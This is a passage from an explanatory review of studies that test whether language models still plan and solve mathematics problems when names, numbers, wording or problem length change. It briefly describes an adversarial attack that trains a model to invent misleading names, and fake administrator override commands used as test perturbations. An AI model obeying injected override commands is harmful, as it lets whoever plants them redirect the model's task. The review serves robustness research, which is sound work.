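A model could also do well on renamed tasks by recognizing the original problem. Google's models show their intermediate tokens, from which Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified Blocks World, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport (a delivery problem) by their structure alone. It never identified the other four domains. If recognition explained its success, renaming should have lowered its performance much more in those four.

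| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Ordinary names | Random strings | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four domains it recognized | 104 | 97 | 7 |
| Four domains it did not recognize | 141 | 134 | 7 |

The model solved seven fewer tasks in each group. In the unrecognized domains, four of the seven were sandwich tasks, and each of the other domains accounted for one. The total for the recognized domains is a net figure that includes a loss of seven Floortile tasks and a gain of four Transport tasks.

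This is good evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro did not depend on recalling the names of famous puzzles, but weaker evidence about how it handles unfamiliar problems. The tasks were new, but all eight domains had been public since at least 2023, and a model can draw on what it learned about a domain without naming it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also needed more computation for the renamed tasks, writing many more intermediate tokens and sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. The ordinary names seem to have reduced the work it had to do, though it could mostly do the extra work without them.

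### Weaker models and misleading names

In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi reported a much larger drop on far easier problems. They gave Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5-72B 40 Blocks World problems and replaced the names in stages. It solved 27 (67.5%) with the ordinary names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 (40%) with all of them. With names replaced, it wrote more plans with malformed actions or actions whose preconditions were false, but it never refused to answer.

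With only 40 problems, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 52.0% to 79.9% at the start and from 26.3% to 55.4% at the end. They overlap slightly, but every stage used the same problems, so the overall decline is more convincing than the overlap suggests. The small rise at the last stage is probably noise. In a separate comparison, the same model solved 30% of one set of ordinary problems and 35% of a set of Mystery problems, a result Debnath and colleagues could not explain. The two sets contained different problems, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of renaming.

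Qwen's relative drop of 41% is about the same as DeepSeek-R1's and seven times Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini may have dropped less than Qwen because it is a stronger model, but the two studies also allowed very different amounts of computation. Debnath and colleagues limited Qwen to 2,048 tokens per answer, about a thirtieth of the length that Gemini's intermediate text sometimes reached. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give several models the same renamed problems and vary the number of tokens each could use. Debnath and colleagues tested no closed frontier models and make no claims about them.

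The choice of new names also matters. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a small language model to invent names that would make other models' plans fail. They rewarded the small model when a target model produced a bad plan, and they used a solver to confirm that each renamed problem still had a solution.

| Names in Blocks World | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini |
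|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89% | 92% |
| Random English words | 56% | 44% |
| Chosen by the trained attacker | 33% | 40% |

The attacker did more damage on a task in which an agent must fetch a key and unlock a door. DeepSeek-R1's success rate fell from 83% with the ordinary names to 73% with random words and 14% with the attacker's names. These are adversarial results, but random words alone also caused large drops in Blocks World. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little with random strings, but Obadinma and Zhu did not test it, so it may do worse with names chosen to mislead it.

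Obadinma and Zhu also asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the attacker's names stood for. It recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies it had failed to plan with, and it planned well once its own translations replaced the names. GPT-4 had mostly failed even with a dictionary. DeepSeek-R1 could translate and plan separately but often failed when it had to do both at once, which suggests that asking a model to translate first might recover much of the lost performance.

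### How a reasoning model adapts to new names

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of QwQ-32B, another open Alibaba model, to find out how a reasoning model handles renamed actions. On 300 puzzles with four blocks, the model solved 96% with the ordinary names and 35% with the original Mystery names. It wrote about 16,200 tokens per puzzle with the Mystery names, compared with 3,600 with the ordinary ones.

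QwQ-32B's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47% across 15 sets of names. It did worst when the new words suggested a different but coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, and better when the words were unrelated. When the names were random strings, it recognized Blocks World and finished in about 2,000 tokens, so Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that a version with random strings was in its training data. Random strings are therefore not always the hardest names for a model, although o1-preview did worse with them than with the Mystery names.

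A language model represents each token internally as a list of numbers, called a vector, which each layer revises using the context. The researchers recorded the vectors for each action name at regular intervals while the model worked. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, vectors for the same action under different names grew more alike, and vectors for different actions moved apart. If the model had been relying only on the everyday meaning of "attack", which meant "pick up" in one set of names, the vector for "attack" should have stayed unlike the vectors for the words that meant "pick up" in other sets.

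To test whether this affected the answers or was only a side effect, the researchers took vectors from late in successful attempts and blended them into the model's early reasoning on new puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to about ten points for some sets of names, but by less on average. The most helpful vectors were averaged over many sets of names, which removed most of what was specific to any one word.

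Adding random vectors to the early layers also helped, perhaps because they weakened the misleading meanings. From the twentieth layer onward, the averaged vectors worked better than random ones. Subtracting the adapted vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones. The effects are modest and come from one model in one domain, but they suggest the adaptation helps the model solve problems.

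The model from which Alibaba developed QwQ-32B adapted in much the same way when it read QwQ-32B's text. The ability therefore seems to exist before a model learns to reason at length, and reasoning gives the model enough text to use it. This could also be why Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote so much more for renamed tasks. This adaptation is hard to explain if a model only matches familiar words, but QwQ-32B still failed on about two thirds of the puzzles with the original Mystery names.

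### Adding one sentence to the problem

Users' instructions often include requirements that standard puzzles don't have. Huang, Mohan and colleagues tested such requirements by adding one sentence to each problem. In the example with three blocks, the sentence might require that whenever the red block moves, the yellow block moves next. The plan then needs six steps instead of four. Another sentence forbids stacks more than one block high, so no plan exists.

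Huang and colleagues had language models either write the plan themselves or translate the problem into a formal language so that a conventional solver could find the plan. The added sentence often halved the share of correct plans with either method. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tested, lost around 30%.

They then renamed everything in 100 Blocks World problems. Renaming alone greatly reduced the accuracy of direct planning but had little effect on translation, because a model can copy a rule into a formal language without knowing what its words mean. Adding a constraint to the renamed problems removed that advantage, and the translation methods lost two thirds or more of their accuracy with all four models in that test.

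Adding a constraint, unlike renaming, changes the problem and can make it harder, so these losses do not measure brittleness alone. But they still matter for a common argument for combining language models with planners. A planner is unaffected by names only once someone has stated the problem correctly in formal terms. If a language model translates the problem and leaves out a constraint, the planner can return a plan that is valid for the translated problem but violates the missing constraint.

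### What classical planners can still guarantee

At least one language model can now solve many hard planning problems even when the words have no meaning. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 of 360 demanding tasks written in random strings. Kambhampati's group was right about the models it tested in 2023, but the general conclusion that language models cannot plan on their own no longer holds.

The group's point about guarantees still holds. A correctly built classical planner returns only valid plans. When Scorpion Maidu failed to solve a task, it had run out of time or memory. A language model can return an invalid plan that looks finished, and it isn't guaranteed to find a plan when one exists.

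Some users also need to know when no plan exists, for instance to certify that an attacker has no route into a computer network. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave o1-preview 100 impossible Blocks World problems. It correctly called 27 of them impossible and wrote full plans for 54. When random strings replaced the names, it called 16 impossible and wrote full plans for 79. In this version, it also wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

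Those results are two years old, and later models may do much better. Corrêa and colleagues counted valid plans, so their scores don't show whether the newer models can recognize an impossible task. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some reason to doubt that they can. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, they tested open models with up to 27 billion weights. Larger models and longer reasoning improved answers about what a single action requires and changes, but barely improved answers about which situations any sequence of actions could reach.

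Classical planners are also still faster and cheaper. In 2024, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on an ordinary Blocks World problem and 111 seconds on one with random strings, and 100 problems cost about $42. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every problem on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) argued that a cheaper language model paired with a verifier could sometimes match o1 at a much lower price.

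Prices have changed since then, but Corrêa and colleagues still found that language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. They also accepted any valid plan, however long, and classical planners keep a decisive lead when the task is to find the shortest one.

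## Familiar questions with changed numbers, wording or irrelevant details

Researchers also alter school mathematics questions by changing a name or number or adding an irrelevant sentence, none of which should trouble anyone who knows the method. Most of these tests start from GSM8K, a public set of more than 8,000 word problems that need only basic arithmetic.

### Turning a question into a template

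In one GSM8K question, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62, so the tube holds 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14 balls.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned this question and 99 others into templates. The template for Sophie's question has gaps for her name, the child's relation to her and the numbers. A program fills the gaps at random, while making sure the toys add up to the stated total, and can therefore calculate the new answer. In one possible version, Maria watches her cousin and gets out 47 blocks, 26 stuffed animals and 38 rings, and the balls bring the total to 206. The method is the same, but the answer is now 206 − (47 + 26 + 38) = 95.

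Now suppose we add to the question that six of the stuffed animals are a little smaller than the rest. The smaller ones still count as toys, so the answer is still 95. A model that subtracts those six because of the added detail would count only 20 animals and answer 101.

Mirzadeh and colleagues wanted to test reasoning rather than arithmetic, so they tried to keep the new numbers close to the originals. But the published template for Sophie's question requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, whereas the original total is 62 and the original answer is 14.

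### What GSM-Symbolic found

Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of each of 100 questions and tested 25 models, most of them small and open. Each prompt gave eight solved examples before the question. The table shows five of the small models, with their accuracy on the original questions and average accuracy on the new versions.

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
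| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0% | 91.8% | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 89.1% | 84.9% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8b | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

Changing only the names did not lower scores. Changing only the numbers lowered scores for three of the five models, and changing both lowered them for four. In the published comparison of all the models, scores fell by between 0.3 points for GPT-4o and 9.2 points for an early Mistral model.

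Irrelevant details lowered accuracy far more. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. When such details were added, accuracy fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 65.7 for Phi-3-mini.

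Showing Phi-3-medium solved examples of the same question without the extra sentence barely helped, raising its score from 29.4% to 30.2%. Oddly, the examples raised the score of a weaker model, Mistral-7b, from 16.2% to 62.5%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically, and cited Kambhampati's work in support.

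### How large a drop must be to exceed chance

A model that gets 90% on one set of 100 questions could easily get 86% on another set that is no harder. If a is its score on the original test, s its score on the changed test and n the number of questions in each, a drop is larger than chance would usually produce when:

a − s > 1.96 × √( a(1 − a)/n + s(1 − s)/n )

The expression under the square root adds the sampling variance of the two scores. The factor 1.96 sets the usual 5% standard: if the model's true accuracy were the same on both tests, a difference this large in either direction would turn up about one time in twenty. With 100 different questions in each test, the smallest drops that pass are:

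| Original score | Smallest drop that exceeds chance |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8 points |
| 90% | 10 points |
| 80% | 13 points |
| 50% | 14 points |

With 1,000 questions in each test, a drop of about 3 points from 90% would be enough.

Perturbed benchmarks have an advantage here because each changed question can be compared with its original. Only the questions on which the model's result changed provide information about the drop. Suppose a model loses six questions out of 100 and gains none. If losses and gains were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so a drop of 6 points is significant at the 5% level. But if the model also gains five questions that it originally got wrong, it must lose 15 for the difference to be significant, which is a net drop of 10 points.

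The 50 versions of each GSM-Symbolic question make the average on the new versions precise, but the original score comes from only 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found it "both striking and concerning" that scores varied between the 50 sets even when only the names changed, and wrote that they would not expect this of a schoolchild who understood the mathematics. Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. A model with an 88.6% chance of getting each question right would show a standard deviation of 3.2 points across sets of 100, so occasional slips could account for all of the variation. The study did not test schoolchildren, who also make occasional slips.

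*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the main test on 20 of the open models. Its analysis lets difficulty vary by question, so it doesn't treat 50 versions of one question as 50 independent pieces of evidence. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change, even before correcting for the number of models tested.

This does not prove that the other 12 were robust, since 100 original questions are too few to detect a small drop. In the first study, 21 of 25 models did better on the originals than on the average new set, which looks like more than luck. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, and if those were slightly easier than the new versions, all the models would tend to score lower on the new ones.

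Długosz and colleagues found that the originals were easier in one way. The new versions contain larger numbers, which language models tend to handle less well. To measure this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers written as digits in a question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

γ is about 5.1 for Sophie's original question and about 7.0 for the version with Maria and 206 toys. After accounting for γ, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models. For five of the eight, the drop was also no longer significant when the solved examples were written in any of four alternative formats, two of which asked the model to write a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself.

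Arithmetic can't fully explain the lost accuracy, though. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) reports that a method relying on running code was the least robust on GSM-Symbolic, although the model handled school arithmetic reliably without it. As with classical planners, exact computation doesn't help if the model sets up the problem wrongly. Newer models also still lost some accuracy, as *MathRobust-LV* (2025) found a drop on GSM-Symbolic in every model it tested, although some of that could again come from the larger numbers.

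### Irrelevant details in newer tests

The large drops from irrelevant details seem to have had a different cause. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release their questions containing such details, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distracting sentence for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. On all 945 questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about as much accuracy as expected from the 2024 results.

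Many of the sentences were not really irrelevant. In one, officials had reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. The replication then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to sort the sentences and kept only the 117 that the model classified as irrelevant, such as a remark that four of the boys in a group were siblings of some of the girls. On the questions containing these sentences, the three models lost between 0 and 2 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero.

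The study tested the same version of GPT-4o that had lost 32 points in the original study, so improvements to the model cannot explain why the drop disappeared. Either many of the original sentences were ambiguous, or the ones left after filtering were easier to ignore. People normally mention facts for a reason, so a model may infer that the questioner wanted the small kiwis left out. But the filter was probably also too strict, since it removed a sentence about last month's sale price, which most readers would ignore when working out what something costs now.

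A language model also did the sorting, so the same sentences might mislead both the sorter and the models under test. Claude Opus 4.6, used as a second sorter, kept 36% of the sentences instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judgments would be a better check. With only 117 questions, the test could easily miss a drop of up to about 4 points, but not one of 32.

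*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) tested more kinds of change on the same 100 original questions. A language model generated the altered questions, and 4,473 remained after automatic checks rejected about a fifth. All the scores below except those in the first row give more weight to questions whose text changed more.

| Type of question | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
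|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrased | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| With typing errors | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| With irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| With contradictory instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |

OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than 3 points of accuracy when questions were paraphrased or included typing errors or irrelevant sentences. GPT-4o-mini lost 21 points when questions included irrelevant sentences. The small open model phi4-mini was the least accurate on the original questions, but irrelevant sentences did not affect its accuracy, so robustness to this change did not always increase with overall ability.

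All four models did worse when the question came with contradictory instructions. The most extreme of these were fake administrator commands to override the task, which are closer to an attack than to the irrelevant details in an ordinary question.

### New numbers that are not larger

Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, changed the numbers in GSM8K questions while avoiding large ones, using an automatic procedure instead of hand-written templates. In one question, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. A language model writes the calculation as a formula, 48 + 48/2, and a program checks that it gives the published answer, 72. The model then marks which numbers can change and proposes new ones, such as 30 friends and "a fifth as many". The program computes the new answer,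 30 + 30/5 = 36.

The model also lists the exact phrases to replace, and the program replaces them. This can introduce errors when the same quantity appears twice in a question. For example, if each chair in a story holds two people and "two people" appears again later, changing only the first mention makes the new answer wrong.

Barker and colleagues started with the 1,885 questions out of 2,000 that GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model, had answered correctly. They gave three open models the 732 altered questions that passed automatic checks.

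| Model | 2,000 originals | 732 altered questions | Published drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 12.2 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 19.4 points |
| Gemma4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 25.8 points |

The published drops are too large for two of the models, because Barker and colleagues measured every drop from 100% when only GPT-OSS had answered all the selected originals correctly. DeepSeek-R1 answered 1,659 of the 2,000 originals correctly, so its accuracy on the 1,885 selected questions was at most 88.0%. If the 732 questions were typical of the 1,885, its drop was at most about 7 points, and the same calculation gives at most about 12 points for Gemma4.

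The figure for GPT-OSS may also be too high. Barker and colleagues selected questions that it had answered correctly once, and a model that sometimes makes mistakes would probably miss a few if asked the same questions again. They did not repeat the original questions to measure this.

Some of the errors may not be arithmetic mistakes. Nobody checked all the altered questions by hand, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that their program could not always extract a final answer from a long or unfinished response. Those failures could help explain why Gemma4 got only 81% of the original questions right, while the much smaller and older Gemma2-9b-it had scored 87% on 100 questions from the same benchmark.

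On two collections of shorter and more regular problems, GPT-OSS answered 98.8% and 100% of the altered questions correctly, so new numbers do not generally prevent it from solving a problem. Accuracy on GSM8K still dropped for these open models, but the study tested no closed frontier models.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) wrote four versions of this problem in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, giving Alice at most seven brothers and seven sisters. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, so neither the structure nor the arithmetic gets harder.

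Each version was run at least 30 times with each of several prompts. GPT-4 answered one version correctly almost every time and another almost never. Chance cannot explain that difference, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would usually score between about 32% and 68% over 30 attempts. On average, GPT-4o was right 58.9% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 50.7% and GPT-4 48.0%. Most other models stayed well below 40%, and many never answered correctly.

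The study's control problems began with the same facts about Alice but asked something else.

| Question | Answer | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | Sisters + 1 | Seeing the family from the brother's side |
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | Brothers | Knowing that siblings share brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | Brothers + sisters | Adding two numbers |
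| How many girls are there in total? | Sisters + 1 | Counting Alice as a girl |

Models that failed the main problem did well on all versions of the controls. They could read the numbers, add them and recognize that Alice was a girl. The last control even has the same answer as the main problem. The models struggled to work out that Alice is one of her brother's sisters. A general method for working that out would have succeeded whatever the numbers were.

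Models sometimes reached the correct answer by a wrong method. When Nezhurina and colleagues read the responses of weak models, they found that some contained several mistakes that happened to produce the right number, and they counted these responses as wrong. If Alice has three brothers and two sisters, a model could give the correct answer, three, by simply repeating the number of brothers. That method would fail if she had three brothers and six sisters.

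Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the original problem became public, solved nearly all versions of that problem but did much worse on a similar one about both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the model had been trained on the original problem. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on that problem, and it showed the same pattern of success and failure.

They therefore tested reasoning models on less exposed problems, including one that replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends. Some models that did very well on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, did badly on this much simpler problem.

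| Reasoning model | MATH-500 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

A distilled model is a smaller one trained on a larger model's output. Reasoning models still did much better than ordinary ones. On average across three of the newer problems, even the largest ordinary models scored well below 20%, while most open reasoning models with about 32 billion weights scored between 30% and 60%. Two closed OpenAI models, o1-preview and o3-mini, scored above 70%, and their scores varied only slightly between versions of a problem. By early 2025, the weakness had shrunk in open reasoning models and largely disappeared in the best closed ones, although nobody outside OpenAI can rule out contamination.

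Nezhurina and colleagues describe the problem as easy for adults and arguably for children, but their main results include no human scores. The large differences between versions do not depend on that claim, because they are differences between the same model's scores.

### Competition mathematics

School questions are now too easy to tell the best models apart, so newer tests alter competition problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 kinds of change to problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Some changes reverse the order of the words or arrange the text in a zigzag on a grid. Others mix the problem with a second one, word by word or letter by letter. The prompt always includes instructions for recovering the original text.

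GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient to the altered prompts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of them. A refusal counts as a failure on the test, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't do the mathematics. The accuracy of open reasoning models fell by up to 54% on average across the changes, and by up to 100% on some of them.

Golikov and colleagues argue that the changes do not affect the problems' difficulty, since a person with pen and paper could undo them. But a model had to do the extra work of restoring the text and also solve the problem within 32,000 tokens. The open models' drops in performance therefore reflect a combination of trouble with scrambled text, too few tokens and failures of mathematical reasoning.

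More ordinary changes can also cause errors in strong models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) extended the template method to olympiad problems. In one template, the side lengths of a triangle are variables, and a short program follows the steps of a geometric proof to compute the answer for any permitted lengths. Rewording that problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. On another problem, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%.

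These are selected examples from single problems, so they show that such failures occur but not how common they are. The number of attempts is also unstated. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which would fit ten attempts at each version. In that case, a fall from ten correct answers to six would happen by chance about 9% of the time, and a fall from six to three about 37% of the time.

### When the familiar method no longer works

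Štefánik and colleagues also altered some olympiad problems so that they had no solution, for example by removing a necessary premise. A model that follows the usual steps will get these problems wrong, because the right response is to say that they cannot be solved. Qwen3.5 fell from 100% to 10% on one such problem, and the smaller Qwen3-8B fell by the same amount on another. Even with ten attempts at each version, these drops would be far too large to attribute to chance.

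Golsefid found a similar weakness with school questions, but it depended on why the question had no answer. The four models noticed missing information in 92% to 95% of cases. When the question rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini noticed the problem in only 7% or 8% of cases, and usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. The much weaker phi4-mini noticed it in 47%.

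The prompt may have encouraged this behavior by asking for a final number, but the models still objected under the same prompt when information was missing. Another language model graded these responses, so having people grade a sample would make the result more reliable. In these results, paraphrasing and irrelevant sentences barely affected o4-mini, but it was no better than GPT-4o-mini at noticing an impossible premise.

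A multiple-choice exam can pose the same kind of problem if the expected answer is missing from the options. Kodavali and Singh replaced the correct option with "None of these" in one set of questions and, as a control, replaced a wrong option with it in another. If a model simply tends to choose or avoid that phrase, it should behave similarly in both sets. A model that picks the most familiar option should do well when the correct option is still there and fail when it is gone.

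## Problems that are longer or built differently from the training examples

Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, its mistakes are independent of one another, and a single mistake ruins the answer. The probability that it completes n steps is then:

p^n

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per step can solve problems with about ten times as many steps at the same rate of success. At 99% accuracy per step, its chance of getting every step right falls to one half after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it does so after 693.

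### Self-correction and correlated mistakes

A model that can repair its mistakes does better than this. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and catches and fixes nine in ten of its errors, its effective accuracy per step is 99.9%, and its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 36.8%.

Mistakes can also cluster. Suppose a model makes no mistakes in nine out of ten attempts, but misreads the task in the tenth and gets a tenth of the steps wrong. Its average accuracy per step is 99%, yet it completes a 1,000-step task without a mistake 90% of the time. Correlated mistakes can also lower the success rate, for instance if a longer text makes every step harder.

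Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent errors fits real models poorly. They propose that small errors build up in attention, the mechanism by which a model picks out the earlier tokens that matter, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy a on a task of length c is:

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

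Here r is a noise rate, q is roughly the number of ways of going wrong, Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. If q is 2, the formula reduces to:

a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98.2% at length 50, 63.2% at length 100 and 22.1% at length 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were the same, accuracy would be 79.5% at length 50 and 40.0% at length 200. When errors build up as in the first case, accuracy therefore stays nearly flat at short lengths and then falls more steeply than it would with independent errors.

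Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a list, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Across about 200,000 prompts, the formula fitted many of the results closely, but it was systematically off in some cases and failed completely in one.

A sharp fall in accuracy as problems get longer does not prove that a model never learned the algorithm, because occasional slips would produce the same fall in a person adding up 1,000 numbers. Better evidence comes from where the first mistake occurs, what kind of mistake it is, and whether the error rate per step rises as the problem grows.

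### Apple's puzzles

The best-known study of such a fall is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025). It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves | 7 to 9 disks |
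| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each color |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Restack n blocks | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model had 25 attempts at each size, without tools, and a simulator checked every move.

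On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds of model scored zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models also wrote less intermediate text, although most were far below their 64,000-token limit.

Including a solution algorithm in the prompt barely helped. For Tower of Hanoi, the algorithm prescribed every move, so the models' continued failure is good evidence that they had trouble carrying out a long procedure. For Checker Jumping, the algorithm only described how to try moves and backtrack, so the models still had to do the search.

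### The replies to Apple

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the study had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write, but a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model stopped "to avoid making this too long".

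Shojaee and colleagues responded by dropping the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also reported that in the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, the first wrong move usually came within the first hundred. Cutting an answer short would not produce a wrong move so early.

Lawsen also noticed that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases too. The correction doesn't explain why models were already failing with three pairs.

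When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi, several models did very well with 15 disks, though in only a few trials. This shows that they could produce the algorithm, a standard programming exercise, but not that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves.

Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, gave models tools to run programs. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles impossible. With tools, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that held four, after a simulation showed that its first plan failed. GPT-4o had the same tools but gave an invalid solution to that puzzle.

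Khan and colleagues also argued that slips could explain the collapse. At 99.99% accuracy per move, a model would complete the 8,191 moves for 13 disks only 44% of the time. But it would complete the 255 moves for eight disks 97.5% of the time, so slips that rare cannot explain a collapse at eight disks.

DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but its success rate collapsed at nine disks. A constant error rate per move could explain the drop, because each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution. Solving 18.2% of puzzles that take 255 moves implies about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, the model would solve only about 3% of nine-disk puzzles, which take 511 moves, and 25 attempts would all fail about 43% of the time.

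Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out slips by running R1 at temperature zero, where it always writes the token with the highest probability instead of choosing partly at random. It still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. But this setting removes only the random choice of tokens, so the attention errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe would remain.

River Crossing is harder to explain in this way. Models could make about a hundred correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but broke the rules of River Crossing by about the fourth of 11 crossings. River Crossing is harder per move, because it takes some searching while Tower of Hanoi follows a simple rule. But three pairs and a boat have at most 128 arrangements, few enough to search by hand. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing may be scarce on the web, which would fit Kambhampati's idea of an "inference horizon"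 set by training.

Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, praised Apple's study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He argued that computers exist to do the long, tedious calculations that people get wrong. It is fair to expect that of a tool, but failing to do it does not show that a system can't reason.

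### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that a quirk in the training of now-obsolete models caused Apple's results, and that "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". He gave no test scores, and no one appears to have published a rerun of Apple's puzzles on GPT-5.5 or its successors.

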